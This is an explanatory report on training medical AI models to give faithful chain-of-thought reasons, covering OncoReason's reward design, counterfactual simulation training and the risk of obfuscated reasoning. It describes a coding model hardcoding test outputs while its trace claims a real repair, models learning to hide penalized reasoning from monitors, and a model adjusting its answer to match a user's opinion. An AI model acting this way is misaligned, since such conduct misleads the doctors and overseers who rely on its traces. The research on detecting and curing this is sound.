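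### Training a model to write expert-like reasons

*OncoReason* (Hemadri, Guruju and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write reasons as well as predictions. The models use the records of cancer patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, to predict whether a patient will be alive and how many months the patient will survive. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example traces from a summary of each patient and the true outcome, so it was explaining an outcome it had been given.

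The models first learned to imitate these traces. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each response as follows:

- 1 point if both the survival status and the number of months were exactly right
- 0.5 points if the number of months was a whole number
- 0.5 points for following the required format exactly, and 0.5 for following it roughly.

A response with the wrong prediction in the right format could therefore earn 1.5 of the 2.5 points. No points were given directly for the medical content of the trace. A trace that helped the model reach the right answer would tend to earn more, but a right answer would earn just as much if the model had ignored the trace.

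Training with traces improved the classification of patients as living or dead. The Llama model's F1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.83, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.84. The average error in predicted survival time was 24 months with or without traces and fell to 22 after reinforcement learning.

Hemadri and colleagues judged the traces by their similarity to reference texts. The best model scored 98 out of 100 on BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, but only 0.37 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share. These scores are hard to reconcile because a nearly identical text should score highly on both. Even a perfect match would show only that the model had learned to imitate its teacher's writing.

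Imitation may make a model's answer depend on its trace, because the two always agree in the training examples. *TRIAGE* is an exception, since it lists evidence for each outcome for every patient. But imitation does not teach the model to disclose why it wrote one argument rather than another. If a detail in the record that the teacher never mentions pushes the model towards "deceased", the model can still write the usual paragraph about cancer stage and tumour markers.

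Rewarding only correct answers may even reduce faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Han and colleagues in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. A programming task in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows how this can happen. A model must repair faulty code and is rewarded if the code passes a set of visible tests. It can earn the same reward without a real repair by storing the expected results in a table, while its trace describes a careful analysis of the fault.

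### Penalizing reasons that look bad

If a developer tries to prevent this by penalizing bad reasoning in the trace, the model could learn to leave that reasoning out without changing its behaviour. Anyone who judged the model by its traces would then overestimate the improvement.

Google's safety report on Gemini 4, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal so that the monitors keep working. Developers can expose a model's reasoning to the training signal by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that this happened in about 8% of the training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

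Training medical traces to look sound carries the same risk. In the invented case of the woman with a lung clot, physicians would probably rate a trace about her calf and pulse above one that said the model had relied on the referring doctor's suspicion. Using those ratings as a reward would teach the model to write about the calf and pulse, but the referring doctor's "?PE" could still raise its estimate to 70%. The ratings would improve, and doctors would no longer see the disclosure that could have warned them about the next patient.

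A medical developer who rewards a model for giving doctors professional-sounding explanations could make its hidden reasoning trace less informative, even without training on the trace directly. In simple test environments, the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalizing a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output also removed the mention from its reasoning, even when the cheating was relevant to the task.

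The experiment did not involve a medical model, so the size of the effect in medicine is unknown. A developer can reduce the risk by penalizing the behaviour itself rather than the trace's description of it. For example, to discourage reliance on "?PE", the developer could compare the predicted risk with and without the phrase and penalize the difference, without using the trace. A system such as MoBayes, which computes the probability separately, can show how it reached the number without a truthful trace.

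### Rewarding traces that predict the model's behaviour

Developers can also reward faithfulness directly if they can measure it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace when it lets a reader predict how the model would answer if the question were different.

The main version uses planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The model answers a two-option question twice, with and without the hint. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the hint, along with the first model's trace and answer, and predicts the first model's answer without the hint. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful.

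In the invented case, suppose the model must decide whether the woman has an embolism or pneumonia. It chooses embolism when the letter contains "?PE" and pneumonia when it does not. If the trace discusses only the calf and the pulse, the simulator will predict embolism either way, and the trace fails. If the trace gives the referring doctor's suspicion as the deciding reason, the simulator can correctly predict pneumonia when "?PE" is absent.

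When a trace fails, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts to pass the simulator's check. Training then makes the successful rewrites more likely and the original failures less likely. A trace also fails if it attributes the answer to a hint that made no difference, so the model cannot succeed by always saying that the hint influenced its answer.

Hase and Potts combine both requirements in one score:

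score = √[detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

The detection rate is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator recognizes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the hint. A model that attributed every answer to the hint would score zero.

Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the traces. Accuracy usually changed by at most one or two points.

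For Qwen3-235B, the training also did 25 points better than the best prompt the researchers tried. The prompts asked for exhaustive reasoning, defined faithfulness, or described the test the model would have to pass. For gpt-oss-120b, the researchers instead tried increasing the amount of reasoning, which made little difference.

In one example, the training changed the trace but not the answer. A user asked whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and said she thought it was not. Before training, the trace justified answering "no" on the grounds that the offence was minor. After training, the trace included an argument that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and a statement that the model would adjust its response to match the user's opinion, and the answer was still "no". A medical model trained this way might still follow a referring doctor's mistaken suspicion,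 but its trace would disclose this, so the doctor reading it would know to look for independent evidence.

### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

The improvement held for hints and question sets not used in training. On six new hints, gpt-oss-120b scored 81%, compared with about 67% when Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without rewriting the traces. They also trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on general knowledge questions and tested it on three other sets, including MedQA. Its scores rose by 28 to 47 points. A model can therefore learn to disclose hints in MedQA's medical licensing questions without training on them, although the general knowledge questions include some on medicine.

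With Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Hase and Potts suspect that the cause is language models' general difficulty with negation. This weakness would matter in medicine, where notes often rule things out. A model that learned to disclose the influence of "?PE" might still not disclose that "PE unlikely" had lowered its estimate.

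Hase and Potts separately trained models on more ordinary changes to a question, such as reversing "most" and "least" or asking about a different substance. This is closer to what a doctor needs when using the model's explanation for one patient to predict its answer for another. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four main question sets, the gain came from the answers becoming more predictable, not from better traces. There was no gain on the general knowledge questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the method works better on questions that require reasoning than on those that test specific knowledge. Many medical exam questions test specific knowledge.

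Training on hints did not improve traces for these ordinary changes, and training on the changes did not improve traces for hints. The models seem to have learned to report the kind of influence they were trained on, rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes rewarding a different aspect of faithfulness, whether the answer depends on the individual steps in the trace. This would discourage traces that play no part in the answer, but it would not expose a hidden influence on the trace, such as "?PE". It would therefore have to be combined with a reward like Hase and Potts's.

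A hospital could adapt their method to risk prediction by changing one item in past records and rewarding traces that let a reader predict how the estimated risk will change. Since the gains have not carried over between kinds of change, the training would need to include many kinds, such as a colleague's suspicion, a normal test result and a missing one. The hospital would also have to hold some kinds out of training to test whether the traces are informative about influences the model has not learned to report.
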